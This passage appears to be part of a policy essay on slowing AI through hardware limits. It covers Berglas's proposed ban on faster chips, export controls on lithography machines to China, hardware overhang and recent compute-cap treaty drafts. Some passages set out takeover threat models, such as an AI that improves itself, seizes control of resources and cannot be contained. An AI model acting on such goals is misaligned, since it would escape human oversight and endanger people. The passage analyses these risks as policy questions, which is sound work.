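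Much of this miss seems to come from the trend he started with. Backblaze's costs fell by 45 per cent in the two years before January 2011, so they halved about every 28 months, not every 12. By Branwen's figures, a dollar bought 20 gigabytes in August 2012. At Backblaze's earlier pace it would have bought about 36 two years later, close to the 33 that he found. This suggests that the industry lost about two years and then improved at roughly its old pace. That supports his view that the industry doesn't make up lost time, but not the idea that one shock slows all later progress. Progress did slow later in the decade, but by then mergers had left only three makers of hard drives, and the flood seems unlikely to explain prices in 2017.

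Soon after the essay appeared, a reader objected online that prices during a shortage are a poor guide to manufacturing costs. The reader expected prices to be back on trend by 2013 because research had continued, but they were not. The reader argued more convincingly that even if a disaster bankrupts a company, others will build new factories as long as they expect a good return, so only something that lowers the expected return will have a lasting effect.

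The floods are a poor model for regulation, though it isn't clear whether they overstate or understate its effects. A flood shuts down factories without warning, and everyone is then eager to rebuild them. A law gives companies time to stockpile, lobby or move abroad, but it stays in force and can forbid the next generation altogether, which a single flood cannot do. The floods do show that customers of a concentrated industry may have no other supplier for a year or two.

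An older case in the essay shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of such a shock. In July 1993 a fire at a Japanese chemical plant cut off most of the world's supply of a resin used to package memory chips, and prices jumped. The industry found substitutes within a week, but the shortage lasted until the end of 1995, which one analyst attributed to other causes.

Another reader doubted that higher prices would deter the people who mattered. Rich buyers would pay ten times as much for chips, the reader argued, and the increase would only undo about five years of Moore's law. The history of deep learning supports this objection, since most of the growth in training compute after 2012 came from developers buying more chips and using them together. Freezing chip technology while letting fabs make as many chips as they could sell would not have prevented most of that growth. To slow current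 kinds of AI, a government would also have to limit the number of chips.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Branwen's main precedent for regulation is the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Berglas had used the same comparison to support his proposed moratorium on faster computers. In 1960 John F. Kennedy predicted that ten, fifteen or twenty countries might have the bomb by 1964. In 2012 Branwen counted eight, and several others had given up their weapons or their programmes.

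Branwen thought chips would be easier to hold back than nuclear weapons. Governments can stop Moore's law by preventing constant improvement, whereas to stop proliferation they have to prevent a country from building even one crude bomb of a kind first made in 1945. The nuclear equivalent of Moore's law would be a country that doubled the power of its bombs every 18 months. Starting from 50 kilotons, it would match the largest bomb ever tested after ten doublings, or 15 years, and would then have to build bombs more powerful than either superpower ever designed. No new nuclear state has done this. Their weapons seem crude beside American and Russian ones, partly because advanced designs take practical know-how that is hard to learn from documents. Branwen concluded that governments can suppress cutting-edge technology much more easily than designs that are decades old.

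The conclusion is plausible, but controlling chip factories helps only if a dangerous AI system requires the most advanced chips. Dangerous nuclear weapons don't require the most advanced technology, which is why governments worry about crude bombs, and the same may be true of AI. As methods improve, chips that are too weak for a dangerous system today may be enough to build one, and by then many companies will know how to make those chips.

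A reader also pointed out a political difference in 2012. The Non-Proliferation Treaty placed no controls on the weapons of the five countries that already had them. It protected their advantage, so they had strong reason to enforce it. An agreement to end Moore's law would bind the countries that make the best chips, and they would give up income and military strength by signing. It would be more like a treaty on carbon emissions, where each country gains by not complying while the others do.

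Branwen replied that a country left outside such an agreement would need decades to catch up without the hundreds of foreign suppliers that a modern fab depends on. That may well be right, but it addresses whether outsiders could undermine the agreement. The reader had asked why its members would make one.

He also drew a discouraging lesson from the same history. In the late 1940s the United States alone had the bomb, and its leaders were nearly certain that the Soviet Union would build one. Some people proposed a world government with sole control of nuclear weapons. The United States chose an arms race instead, even though the danger from nuclear weapons was far clearer then than the danger from AI was in 2012.

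### Branwen's doubts about China

All this depended on the leading fabs staying in friendly countries. The architect of Loongson, a Chinese processor, had predicted parity with Intel and its rivals in 20 years, which Branwen took to mean 2031. Brain emulation might become feasible in the 2040s on the estimates he used, and by then the leading fabs could all be Chinese.

In *Slowing Moore's Law*, Branwen called it a remote possibility that China would join a plan to slow chipmaking. He argued that its government depended on economic growth for its authority, and that large chip companies would have the money and connections to defeat any restriction. He also thought Chinese officials saw international agreements as tools of a system stacked against China, and felt entitled to do whatever the West had done at the same stage of development, as they did with carbon emissions. More speculatively,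 he suggested that Chinese people might feel less anxious than Westerners about intelligent machines. He expected many of these attitudes to change before 2040, but did not want to rely on it.

What governments later did avoided most of these problems, because China was no longer a partner whose consent they needed. It was the target.

### From the factory to the machines inside it

In 2012 Branwen mentioned lithography machines only to illustrate how much a fab costs, giving their price as about $40 million. The machines turned out to be a narrower chokepoint than the fab.

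Lee (2026) explains in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* that older lithography machines print circuits with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a wavelength of 193 nm. In the best version, immersion DUV, a thin layer of water between the lens and the silicon focuses the light more sharply. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light and can print much finer patterns in fewer steps. A fab without EUV can still make fairly advanced chips by printing a layer in several passes, but each extra pass adds a chance of misalignment or defects, so fewer of the chips work. ASML was still the only maker of EUV machines in September 2026.

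Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, identified lithography as a key constraint on China's ability to make chips of 45 nm and below. Only Dutch and Japanese companies sold the necessary machines. Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, compared possible targets for controls. He considered general-purpose AI software a hopeless target, because companies deliberately gave it away, and chips a risky one. When US controls stopped Intel from supplying the Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer, its builders used Chinese-designed processors, and less than a year and a half later it was the fastest computer in the world. The controls had given China's chip industry both experience and hundreds of millions of dollars.

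Chipmaking equipment looked like a much better point of control. American companies had 47 per cent of the world market, Japanese companies 30 per cent and Dutch companies 17 per cent. The Dutch company ASML made only a few dozen of its most advanced machines a year, at $116 million each, and could not keep up with orders. Machines so large and rare are hard to smuggle, and Flynn thought they would be very hard to copy.

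In their joint paper, Khan and Flynn asked the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to stop licensing sales to China of lithography machines for making chips at 45 nm and below. These sales already needed a licence, but the governments usually granted one. As China's existing equipment wore out, its more advanced fabs would face closure, and its share of world capacity, adjusted for quality, would drop from 3 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Khan and Flynn wanted the democracies to keep selling China finished chips for peaceful commercial use, so that it would stay dependent on them.

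This approach uses Branwen's chokepoint for nearly the opposite purpose. Khan and Flynn expected the lost production to move to Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, so the world would make as many chips as before. ASML's chief executive similarly said that when the company could not ship to one country, it would ship to another. Such controls can show whether chipmaking is as concentrated as Branwen believed and whether governments can exploit that concentration. They do not show whether governments could slow computing everywhere, because nobody has used them for that.

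### Controls on equipment since 2019

The Dutch government let ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China lapse in 2019. *AI Export Controls for National Security*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), credits American efforts with this change of course. The US National Security Commission on AI also recommended controls on chipmaking equipment, preferably together with the Dutch and Japanese (Abdelhady, 2020, *National Security Commission on AI Recommends Export Controls on Semiconductor Hardware*).

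Older American controls had large gaps. According to CSET's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, they covered some tools for lithography and for depositing material on the silicon, but none for etching it, and officials approved most licence applications. The October 2022 rule went much further, restricting advanced chips, computers containing them and certain items for making chips. The government's stated concerns, quoted in *United States Announces Export Controls*, were military planning, weapons design and surveillance.

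American rules on chipmaking have limited reach because the most important machine is Dutch. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, found key gaps between American law and the laws of allied countries, including in the rules on services, which determine whether engineers may maintain a machine after its sale. In 2026 members of Congress tried to resolve the problem with the Match Act. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), the bill as it stood in October would have barred ASML from selling or servicing chipmaking machines in China, costing it up to $9 billion in sales.

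The Dutch government called the US attempt to restrict ASML's exports unacceptable between partners, Stanciuc reported in November in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act* (The Hague Insider, 2026) describes a parliament united behind ASML. Beijing had objected in July, when US lawmakers moved to attach the MATCH Act and two other export bills to the annual defence bill. It saw the bills as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

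On the morning of 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) still described a delay as possible. Later that day, a senior House Republican published the text of the defence bill, which included the Match Act. In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) quote a former White House official who considered this version of the act softer than the original. It would still ban exports to China of several advanced tools that use American technology and that companies may now sell there. The House had not yet voted, so the Match Act was not law.

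The dispute is evidence against Branwen's hope that a few friendly governments could act together. The Netherlands has the industry's best chokepoint and would bear much of the cost of using it. If it resists losing one customer for the sake of an ally's security, it is very unlikely to agree to stop selling its best machines to anyone because of a risk from future AI.

### How far China has come

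Khan and Flynn predicted that without EUV machines China would not get past 7 nm for the foreseeable future, and that its prospects of building all its own equipment were bleak. CSIS was more sceptical of controls in *Managing Semiconductor Exports to China*. It argued that the United States would not stop China from making basic chips, just as it had not stopped Japan or Korea, and that broad restrictions would hurt American companies more than Chinese ones.

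The Kirin 9030 Pro, a phone processor that Huawei designed and SMIC manufactured, was the most advanced chip made in China when it came out in late 2025. Lee cites the research company SemiAnalysis, which likened its performance to that of a leading Android phone three years older. In 2020 Khan and Flynn had put SMIC half a decade behind the leaders. Because one figure compares the speed of phones and the other compares generations of manufacturing, they do not prove that the gap has narrowed, but they suggest that seven years without EUV have not made it much wider.

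China's own lithography machines came sooner than some experts had expected. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that China would begin commercial production of immersion DUV machines in the mid-2030s. A month later the news site The Information, citing two people familiar with the programme, reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun mass-producing them. SMIC and two other Chinese chipmakers were to receive the first machines before the end of the year. *Mid-2030s at the earliest* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, reports that ASML's shares fell by more than 7 per cent on the news. Immersion DUV machines print 28 nm features in a single pass and can reach 7 nm with several.

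James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts Chinese production at only five DUV machines a year, compared with 130 from ASML. China also has a prototype EUV machine, but it had not made any chips by August 2026. An analyst Lee interviewed thought the hard part was now building the DUV machines reliably, continuing to improve them and getting enough working chips out of them.

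Chinese companies have since become more confident. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Huawei now expects its next AI processor, the Ascend 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than originally planned. But a launch date is weak evidence of how many such chips SMIC can make or how well they perform, and the newspaper has an interest in reporting good news.

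The forecast about EUV has held up well so far, but the one about equipment looks more doubtful. Flynn had observed that earlier, lenient controls had not led China to replace foreign equipment, probably because the equipment was difficult and expensive to make. Stricter controls gave Chinese chipmakers a much better reason to buy from domestic suppliers, and the state a better reason to fund those suppliers. It is harder to say whether the controls also led to the new DUV machines, since China had wanted independence in chips since at least 2015. The forecast that China's 45 nm fabs would close remains untested, because ASML could still sell older machines there.

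With five years to go, parity in 2031 looks possible only if China produces a working EUV machine soon or finds a way to do without one. The United States and its allies could still slow the most advanced chipmaking by themselves, as they could have in 2012, but they would need China's agreement once it can make such chips with its own machines.

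## Banning or capping faster computers

Branwen asked how governments could slow the arrival of faster chips. Four years earlier, Berglas had asked them to forbid faster chips altogether. This was the most restrictive of the early proposals, and he argued for it roughly as follows:

1. A computer that programs as well as people do can improve its own program again and again, so it will soon be far more intelligent than anyone.
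2. Control over the world helps with almost any goal, and an AI that has such control gains nothing from sharing resources with people.
3. Nobody could keep such an AI locked up for long, or count on it to be friendly.
4. Governments cannot stop people from writing the program, because that would mean stopping the spread of knowledge.
5. Governments can stop the production of faster chips, which takes large investments, big teams of specialists and extremely precise machinery.
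6. They should therefore outlaw faster chips and so starve any AI of computing power.

Berglas used the control of nuclear fuel as his precedent. He wrote that an atomic bomb is relatively easy to make once someone has enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but that the fuel is very hard to make, and "That is why we are alive today." He argued that people would refuse even a safe, affordable car that ran on plutonium, because they would not want plutonium scattered throughout society. He wanted them to feel the same way about fast computers.

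The comparison with nuclear weapons works in one respect, since in both cases the knowledge spreads easily and the equipment doesn't. But physics fixes how much uranium a bomb needs, while the computing power needed for a given AI ability falls as methods improve. Governments also controlled plutonium from the start, whereas fast processors were already in people's homes by 2008.

Berglas did not think people would miss faster computers much. His proposed benchmark was a processor running at 10 megahertz (10 million cycles per second) with one megabyte of memory, about what a desktop computer had in 1990. He said this was a thousand times less powerful than computers of his day but enough for nearly all of the most useful applications, except perhaps video games with elaborate graphics. Programmers would have to write smaller programs, which he thought would also be more reliable.

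Joy had proposed the kind of restriction that Berglas thought impossible. He called it relinquishment, meaning giving up certain kinds of research. MIT Technology Review's *Intelligent Machines* (2000), a column published a few months after Joy's article, rejected the idea as arrogant because people can't foresee what a technology will lead to. Its example was the shared computers of 1963, whose builders only wanted to spread the cost of a $2 million processor among many users. This is a fair point against anyone who is sure that a line of research will end badly, but it gives no reason to think the research is safe.

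Berglas later gave up his proposal and, according to Sotala and Yampolskiy, no longer believed that anyone could prevent AGI. They do not say why. The January 2012 draft still calls for the moratorium, so he must have changed his mind between then and the publication of their survey.

### What people would lose

Branwen had warned of lost lives and harm to poor countries, but Berglas thought much less would be lost, because he believed ordinary software had plateaued in the 1980s. Word processors, spreadsheets, databases and email already existed then, and he thought programs had since slowed down about as much as hardware had sped up.

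Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made a milder claim of this kind, suggesting that hardware was already good enough for many applications that help people communicate and deliberate. In *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's notes on part of the book, Kenzi Amodei objected that people in the 1800s probably thought they had enough machines, and people in the 1960s probably thought they had plenty of computing power. Amodei argued that people who think they have enough are therefore unlikely to know what they would be giving up. This is a serious problem for Berglas's benchmark, which would have been fine for office work in 1990 but would be useless for a modern weather forecast.

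The harm done by delay also depends on whose lives count. According to the same notes, Bostrom thought faster hardware was probably bad from an impersonal perspective, which gives future generations the same weight as people alive now. Most people alive now will die within a century, and advanced technology might save some of them, so anyone who counts only their interests has a reason to want it soon. According to the notes, however, once society has even a modest chance of greatly extending life by other means, people alive now have much more to lose from a catastrophe and should become more cautious.

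Amodei also questioned whether waiting is as safe as Bostrom assumed. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but see no sign of any civilisation that has spread among them, so some step towards spreading must be extremely hard. If that step is still ahead of humanity, something usually destroys civilisations before they spread. An AI that killed its makers and then colonised space would be as visible as a civilisation that had done so, so the danger is probably something else, perhaps something that comes before AI. A commenter objected that an AI could destroy a civilisation and then stay at home. The argument is very speculative, but a long moratorium leaves people exposed to every other danger without whatever help AI might have given.

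A ban does this much harm because it takes fast chips away from everyone to stop one use of them. A narrower ban would need to define that use. The sociologist James Hughes, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy cite, drew a similar contrast with the treaties against biological weapons. Countries gave up the weapons but kept peaceful research, such as vaccine development, and Hughes saw no similar line between safe and dangerous AGI research. Berglas's proposal avoided the problem by banning fast chips for every purpose.

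### The machines that already exist

A ban on new chips leaves the old ones in use. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite studies in which the largest botnets had up to 350,000 hijacked computers. Berglas estimates that a brain has the power of ten thousand desktop computers, so such a botnet would have the power of 35 brains if an AI could divide its work among the computers without any loss, which is a generous assumption. Berglas's moratorium would stop this number from growing but would not reduce it.

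If governments also replaced every computer with one that met his benchmark, each machine would have a thousandth of the power. It would then take ten million machines to match one brain, and the largest botnet would fall short by a factor of nearly thirty. On Berglas's figures, most of the protection therefore comes from destroying existing computers. This is also by far the hardest part of his plan, since it would mean collecting machines from offices and homes all over the world, and he does not explain how anyone would do it.

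### If one country refuses

Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that a catastrophe might follow if even a single country refused to cooperate. They cite nuclear disarmament and climate change as cases where global cooperation has been very hard to achieve. A limit on AGI research might even make other countries work faster, because the first to succeed would gain an immense advantage. They also cite the economist James Miller, who thought a country might start a nuclear war to stop a rival it believed was close to AGI.

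*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates how soon other developers would catch up if only some countries stopped. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped together but did not enforce the rules elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

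These estimates are for a halt to AI development. A ban on chip production should work better against a country that refuses to join, because that country would need its own advanced fabs, and few countries have them. But the ban would not stop a country that does. Berglas never discusses what governments should do about such a country, although his comparison with nuclear fuel raises the question.

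### Why Sotala and Yampolskiy rejected relinquishment

Sotala and Yampolskiy trace relinquishment back to the novelist Samuel Butler, who in the nineteenth century called for "war to the death" against machines. They found that most writers rejected broad relinquishment. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, would ban only some dangerous aspects of a technology and let general work continue.

The environmental writer Bill McKibben, who was mainly concerned with genetic engineering, had offered precedents for giving up a technology. China gave up seafaring in the 1400s and Japan gave up firearms in the 1600s. More recently, Western countries had abandoned the pesticide DDT, the CFC gases that damage the ozone layer, and genetically modified crops. None of these examples persuaded Sotala and Yampolskiy. Japan later fought in the Second World War, China now has a navy, and American farmers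 grow modified crops on a large scale. DDT and CFCs had reasonable substitutes, but AGI probably does not have one.

They concluded that giving up AGI was not viable. No one had ever permanently given up a general technology with many uses, and they saw no theoretical reason to expect that to change. Such proposals also had most of the problems of ordinary regulation, only worse. They supported regulation despite its problems because they thought an arms race over AGI was among the worst possible outcomes.

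Sotala and Yampolskiy's verdict is convincing about a permanent ban on AGI research, but less so about Berglas's proposal, because he hoped for a delay and several of McKibben's examples lasted a long time before they ended. They also object that researchers could work on AGI in secret and that nobody can define it precisely. Berglas proposed restricting chips to avoid these difficulties, since a processor's speed is easy to define. Their survey offers no separate argument against restricting hardware. The objection about general use applies to chips too, probably with more force than to AGI research, because far more people depend on chips.

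### When software lags behind hardware

Hardware overhang is spare computing power that a new method or a lifted restriction could put to use immediately. People cite it both for and against limits on AI, often without noticing that they are making different arguments.

The early argument assumed that AGI only needed a new idea. Chips would get cheaper in the meantime, so the later the idea came, the more computing power there would be to run it. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought there might then be enough cheap hardware for thousands or millions of AGIs, possibly thinking much faster than people. Developers could copy each improvement to millions of servers and replace a growing part of the workforce very quickly. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg had discussed this possibility in 2010, as had Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon in 2012.

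By Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, the fastest supercomputer of November 2012 could have run 100 minds at human speed if anyone had had the program. If speeds double every two years and the idea needed to write that program arrives in 2032, the fastest machine could run about 100,000 minds from the first day. If governments had frozen computer speeds in 2012, it could run only 100.

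By this argument, Berglas's moratorium would make the arrival of AGI less sudden. Slowing hardware progress might not, if it also delayed the discovery of the idea. For example, if speeds doubled only every four years, and researchers found the idea in 2052 because they had less computing power for experiments, the number of minds would again be about 100,000.

Bostrom thought a large overhang was mostly bad. According to *Superintelligence 27*, he expected it to cause a faster intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build more and more capable successors. People would have less time to respond and less chance to limit the hardware an AI could reach. Cheap computing power would also help small projects compete, and he expected them to care less about safety. More hardware would let developers succeed by brute force, with less understanding of what they were building.

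But he also saw an advantage in a fast transition, because one project might then get so far ahead that it could prevent the others from competing. Sotala and Yampolskiy report an argument that a slow transition could be just as bad as a fast one, because many AGIs would have time to compete with each other and those least constrained by respect for human values might win.

Speeding up AI software could reduce an overhang without slowing hardware. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy cite, suggested investing in AGI early, while hardware was still primitive enough for progress to be gradual. Goertzel and Pitt could have agreed completely with Berglas about the danger of spare computing power and still given governments the opposite advice.

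Deep learning developers used larger clusters as soon as they could get them, whereas in the early picture computers stood idle while developers waited for an idea. Training a model does still take far more computation than running it. Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, estimated that a model like GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year, needed 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to process text at human speed. Even at the higher figure, a cluster the size of Colossus 2 has enough raw speed for about 300,000 copies. Newer models may need more, but a company that trained a human-level system on such a cluster could still run a very large number of copies as soon as training finished.

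### When a pause holds back training

Since 2023, opponents of a pause in AI development have used the word "overhang" for a different argument. If governments banned training runs above the present size while fabs kept making chips, companies would still have a reason to buy the chips, because they could use them to run existing models. When the pause ended, developers could move all of these chips to training at once, and AI would improve in a sudden jump instead of step by step.

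Suppose the pause lasts three years and the stock of AI chips doubles every year. At the end there are eight times as many chips, so the largest training run can be eight times as large. If chip production stops when the pause begins, the stock stays the same, apart from chips that wear out. If fabs keep producing chips at the same rate as in the year before the pause, the stock grows to two and a half times its original size.

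Methods may also improve during the pause. Ho and colleagues estimated a sixfold improvement each year, which would make the same compute 216 times as effective after three years. The table compares the effective training compute available at the end of the pause with that at the start.

| | Methods do not improve | Methods improve sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| Production stops | 1× | 216× |
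| Chip stock doubles each year | 8× | 1,728× |

Capability rises only with the logarithm of compute, so the larger factors are less alarming than they look. On Ho and colleagues' scale, a factor of 1,728 raises capability by about 1.25 points, a bit more than twice the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The extra chips account for only about 0.35 points of this. Without a pause, capability would have risen by about 1.65 points over the same three years. AI would therefore be less capable the day after the pause than without one, but most of three years' progress might arrive in the few months that a large training run takes.

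If methods improved more slowly because nobody could test them at large scale, extra chips would make up a larger share of the jump.

The simple answer to this argument is to lift the limit gradually. A government that let training runs double in size every six months would spread the effect of the extra chips over a year and a half. But the pause might collapse before the government chose to end it. Each year developers would have more idle chips, so they would have more to gain from breaking the rules and could do it faster.

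Scher and colleagues discuss this risk in terms of breakout time, the time a country that abandons an agreement needs to build the forbidden AI. If the agreement leaves AI chips in existence, a country might build it too quickly for others to intervene, but it might need a decade or more just to rebuild the chips and their supply chain if governments had dismantled them. Scher and colleagues still choose to keep the chips so that people can go on using today's AI, and hope that close monitoring and a willingness to enforce the rules will be enough.

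In both arguments, the danger comes from a large stock of chips that dangerous AI does not yet use, and limiting chip production keeps that stock smaller. Hardware overhang is therefore a good objection to a pause on training alone, but a poor one to Berglas's moratorium. Companies might design faster chips during a moratorium and rush them into production as soon as it ended. But they would have to build or refit factories to make them in quantity, so most of the extra computing power would arrive over several years.

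### The return of the ban

In 2008, Berglas dismissed the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's plan to build a friendly AI as wishful thinking. In March 2023, an open letter asked AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He called for a ban himself, writing in TIME that the moratorium should be worldwide and indefinite, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces.

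He wanted governments to shut down all large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and set a ceiling on the compute used in any training run, which they would lower as training methods became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he thought members should be willing to destroy the cluster from the air, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. In a later note he said he was not suggesting that they use nuclear weapons first. He admitted that attacking a country over a treaty it had never signed would be extraordinary, but cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent.

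Yudkowsky's proposal comes closest to Berglas's, because it would shut down existing machines and assumes the alternative is extinction. Unlike Berglas, Yudkowsky addressed the problem of a country that refuses to join. His plan would not restrict ordinary computers. He did not expect anyone to adopt it, and he wrote that he had spent twenty years trying to find alternatives.

Other proposals of that year would have let some advanced work continue. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) describes a single secure facility where researchers could train models above a certain amount of compute. Member countries would require cloud companies to prevent such runs everywhere else. *Taking control* (2023) puts the limit for outside developers at 10²⁴ FLOP and leaves most AI development unaffected. Like Berglas's proposal, MAGIC relies on controlling hardware, but it is based on the assumption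 that experts could eventually build a safe AGI, which he doubted.

Miotti (2023) turned the idea into a draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. It would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and require developers of systems above 10²¹ FLOP to show that they follow safety rules. Because methods improve, the member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit. They would also ban AGI, however little compute it took. The ban covers possession and use as well as development, so GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train by the estimate Aguirre cites, would have become illegal although it was already in use. Berglas had instead wanted to destroy the computers.

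*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) compares several plans of this kind. One, by a writer named Bilge, would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and bar the laboratory itself from exceeding 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, wanted to limit both training and speed. He left the figures open in 2023. In an expanded version of the proposal in 2025, he proposed capping the total compute behind any AI output at 10²⁷ FLOP and the speed at which a model runs at 10²⁰ FLOP/s. By his conversion, that speed corresponds to about 100,000 H100s. Colossus 2 at top speed could reach the cap on total compute in about four days.

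Aguirre's speed limit is closer to the early proposals than most recent ones are, because Berglas also wanted to limit how fast computers run. But Aguirre had a different concern, that people could not supervise an AI that worked much faster than they could think. He compared computing power to enriched uranium, as Berglas had, because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Unlike Berglas, he expected the computer industry to flourish under the limit, with companies making permitted systems better and more specialised.

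Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted the most detailed of these agreements, which the United States and China would lead. It would ban training new models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for training above 10²². Groups of more than 16 H100s, or an equivalent number of other chips, could operate only in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half its top speed, a cluster of that size, the largest allowed without monitoring, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

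The draft goes beyond the others in two ways. First, Scher and colleagues want governments to find existing AI chips and monitor them. They argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, so old chips would still matter even if new ones soon far outnumbered them. Second, they want to restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every kind of thinking. The draft thus combines Berglas's control of hardware with Joy's control of knowledge.

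| Proposal | What it limits | Limit | Existing hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berglas | All processors | No faster ones; 10 MHz as a benchmark | Ideally destroyed |
| Yudkowsky in TIME | Training and large clusters | A ceiling that falls over time | Large clusters shut down |
| *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* | Training outside one facility | 10²⁴ FLOP in *Taking control* | Kept, with monitoring and controls |
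| Miotti | Training and use of large models | 10²⁴ FLOP | Large concentrations reported |
| Aguirre | Training and running speed | 10²⁷ FLOP and 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Kept |
| Scher and colleagues | Training, unmonitored clusters and research | 10²⁴ FLOP and 16 H100s | Located and monitored |

None of these plans has become a treaty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that theirs lacks political support and describe how governments could start with smaller steps, such as measures to build trust and make AI development more open.

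All the recent proposals exempt ordinary computers. Berglas could not exempt them, because he thought a clever enough program might run on one. Today's leading models need large numbers of specialised chips, so governments can limit those chips and leave phones and laptops alone. Aguirre calculated that the RTX 4090, one of the best graphics cards for home computers, would take about a thousand years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP.

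This advantage will shrink if methods keep improving. A single RTX 4090 graphics card running at top speed can do about 10²² operations in a year, a hundredth of Scher and colleagues' main limit. At the threefold yearly improvement they assume, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Nobody knows whether such a model would be dangerous, so Scher and colleagues set the limit low. If it were dangerous and research continued, governments would have to choose between letting anyone with a good graphics card train one and restricting home computers, as Berglas had proposed. Scher and colleagues think that monitoring ordinary computers would be wrong even if it were possible.

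## Where to draw the line between ordinary and dangerous computing

Any rule on dangerous computing has to define it, and Goertzel and Pitt doubted that anyone could do this for AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy report the pair's objection that no clear boundary separates narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, from AGI. A ban on AGI research would then either miss much of that research or cover a great deal of ordinary programming. Sotala and Yampolskiy partly agreed. They treat narrow AI and AGI as separate categories only for simplicity, without assuming that the real difference is so clear.

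An amount of compute seems to get round this problem because it is simply a number. Developers know it roughly in advance, since they have to reserve the chips, and others can estimate it afterwards. For a language model, the usual estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

where a token is a word or piece of a word in the training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per weight to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct the weight. Models that took more compute are also more capable on average, and a high enough threshold leaves universities and small companies alone.

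The compute used to train a model does not directly measure its capabilities. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, based on the 37 billion weights it uses for each token and the 14.8 trillion tokens in its training data. That is a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4, a clearly weaker model that came out 21 months earlier. Nor does compute show what a model has learned. The US executive order of 2023 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models but 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

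A compute threshold therefore leaves Goertzel and Pitt's objection unanswered. It replaces the boundary they could not find, between ordinary and dangerous computing, with one that is easy to measure, and this helps only while the two roughly coincide. The United States had already spent two decades trying to solve the same problem for supercomputers.

### Speed limits for supercomputers

Until the mid-1980s, the United States controlled exports of nearly all computers to communist countries. This became impossible once manufacturers all over the world were producing millions of personal computers. In January 1985, the Commerce Department lifted controls on the first of these, such as the IBM PC-XT. The government then had to define which computers it still wanted to restrict.

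*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study commissioned by the US government, describes how that definition changed. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the only serious makers of supercomputers, agreed to control exports jointly. They kept a list of the ten or so fastest machines and added new ones that exceeded 100 million FLOP/s. In 1988 the Commerce Department proposed a public limit of 160 million, the top speed of the Cray-1, which was then twelve years old.

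In 1990 the Western allies adopted a common measure, millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). It gives each processor a rating of

R × (1/3 + W/96)

where R is the number of operations it can do per second, in millions, and W is the length in bits of the numbers it works with. A processor that uses 64-bit numbers gets full credit for its speed, and one that uses 32-bit numbers gets two thirds. The ratings of all the processors in a machine are then added up, with a discount for the extra ones. The result is a theoretical maximum, so nobody has to run a test program.

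| Date | Limit | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 100 million FLOP/s | Agreement between the United States and Japan |
| June 1991 | 195 MTOPS | The same agreement, renegotiated |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | US regulations |
| October 1995 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones | Countries such as China and Russia |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | The same countries |
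| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | The same countries |

The rows do not cover exactly the same sales, but the trend is clear enough. Between 1991 and 2002 the limit rose almost a thousandfold, doubling about every 13 months.

The limit that defined a supercomputer rose because ordinary machines kept reaching it. The law now treated makers of workstations, the powerful desktop computers that engineers used, as supercomputer companies. When Bill Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in 1993, an employee asked him to raise the limit because the company was building workstations that exceeded it. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and favoured some form of indexing instead.

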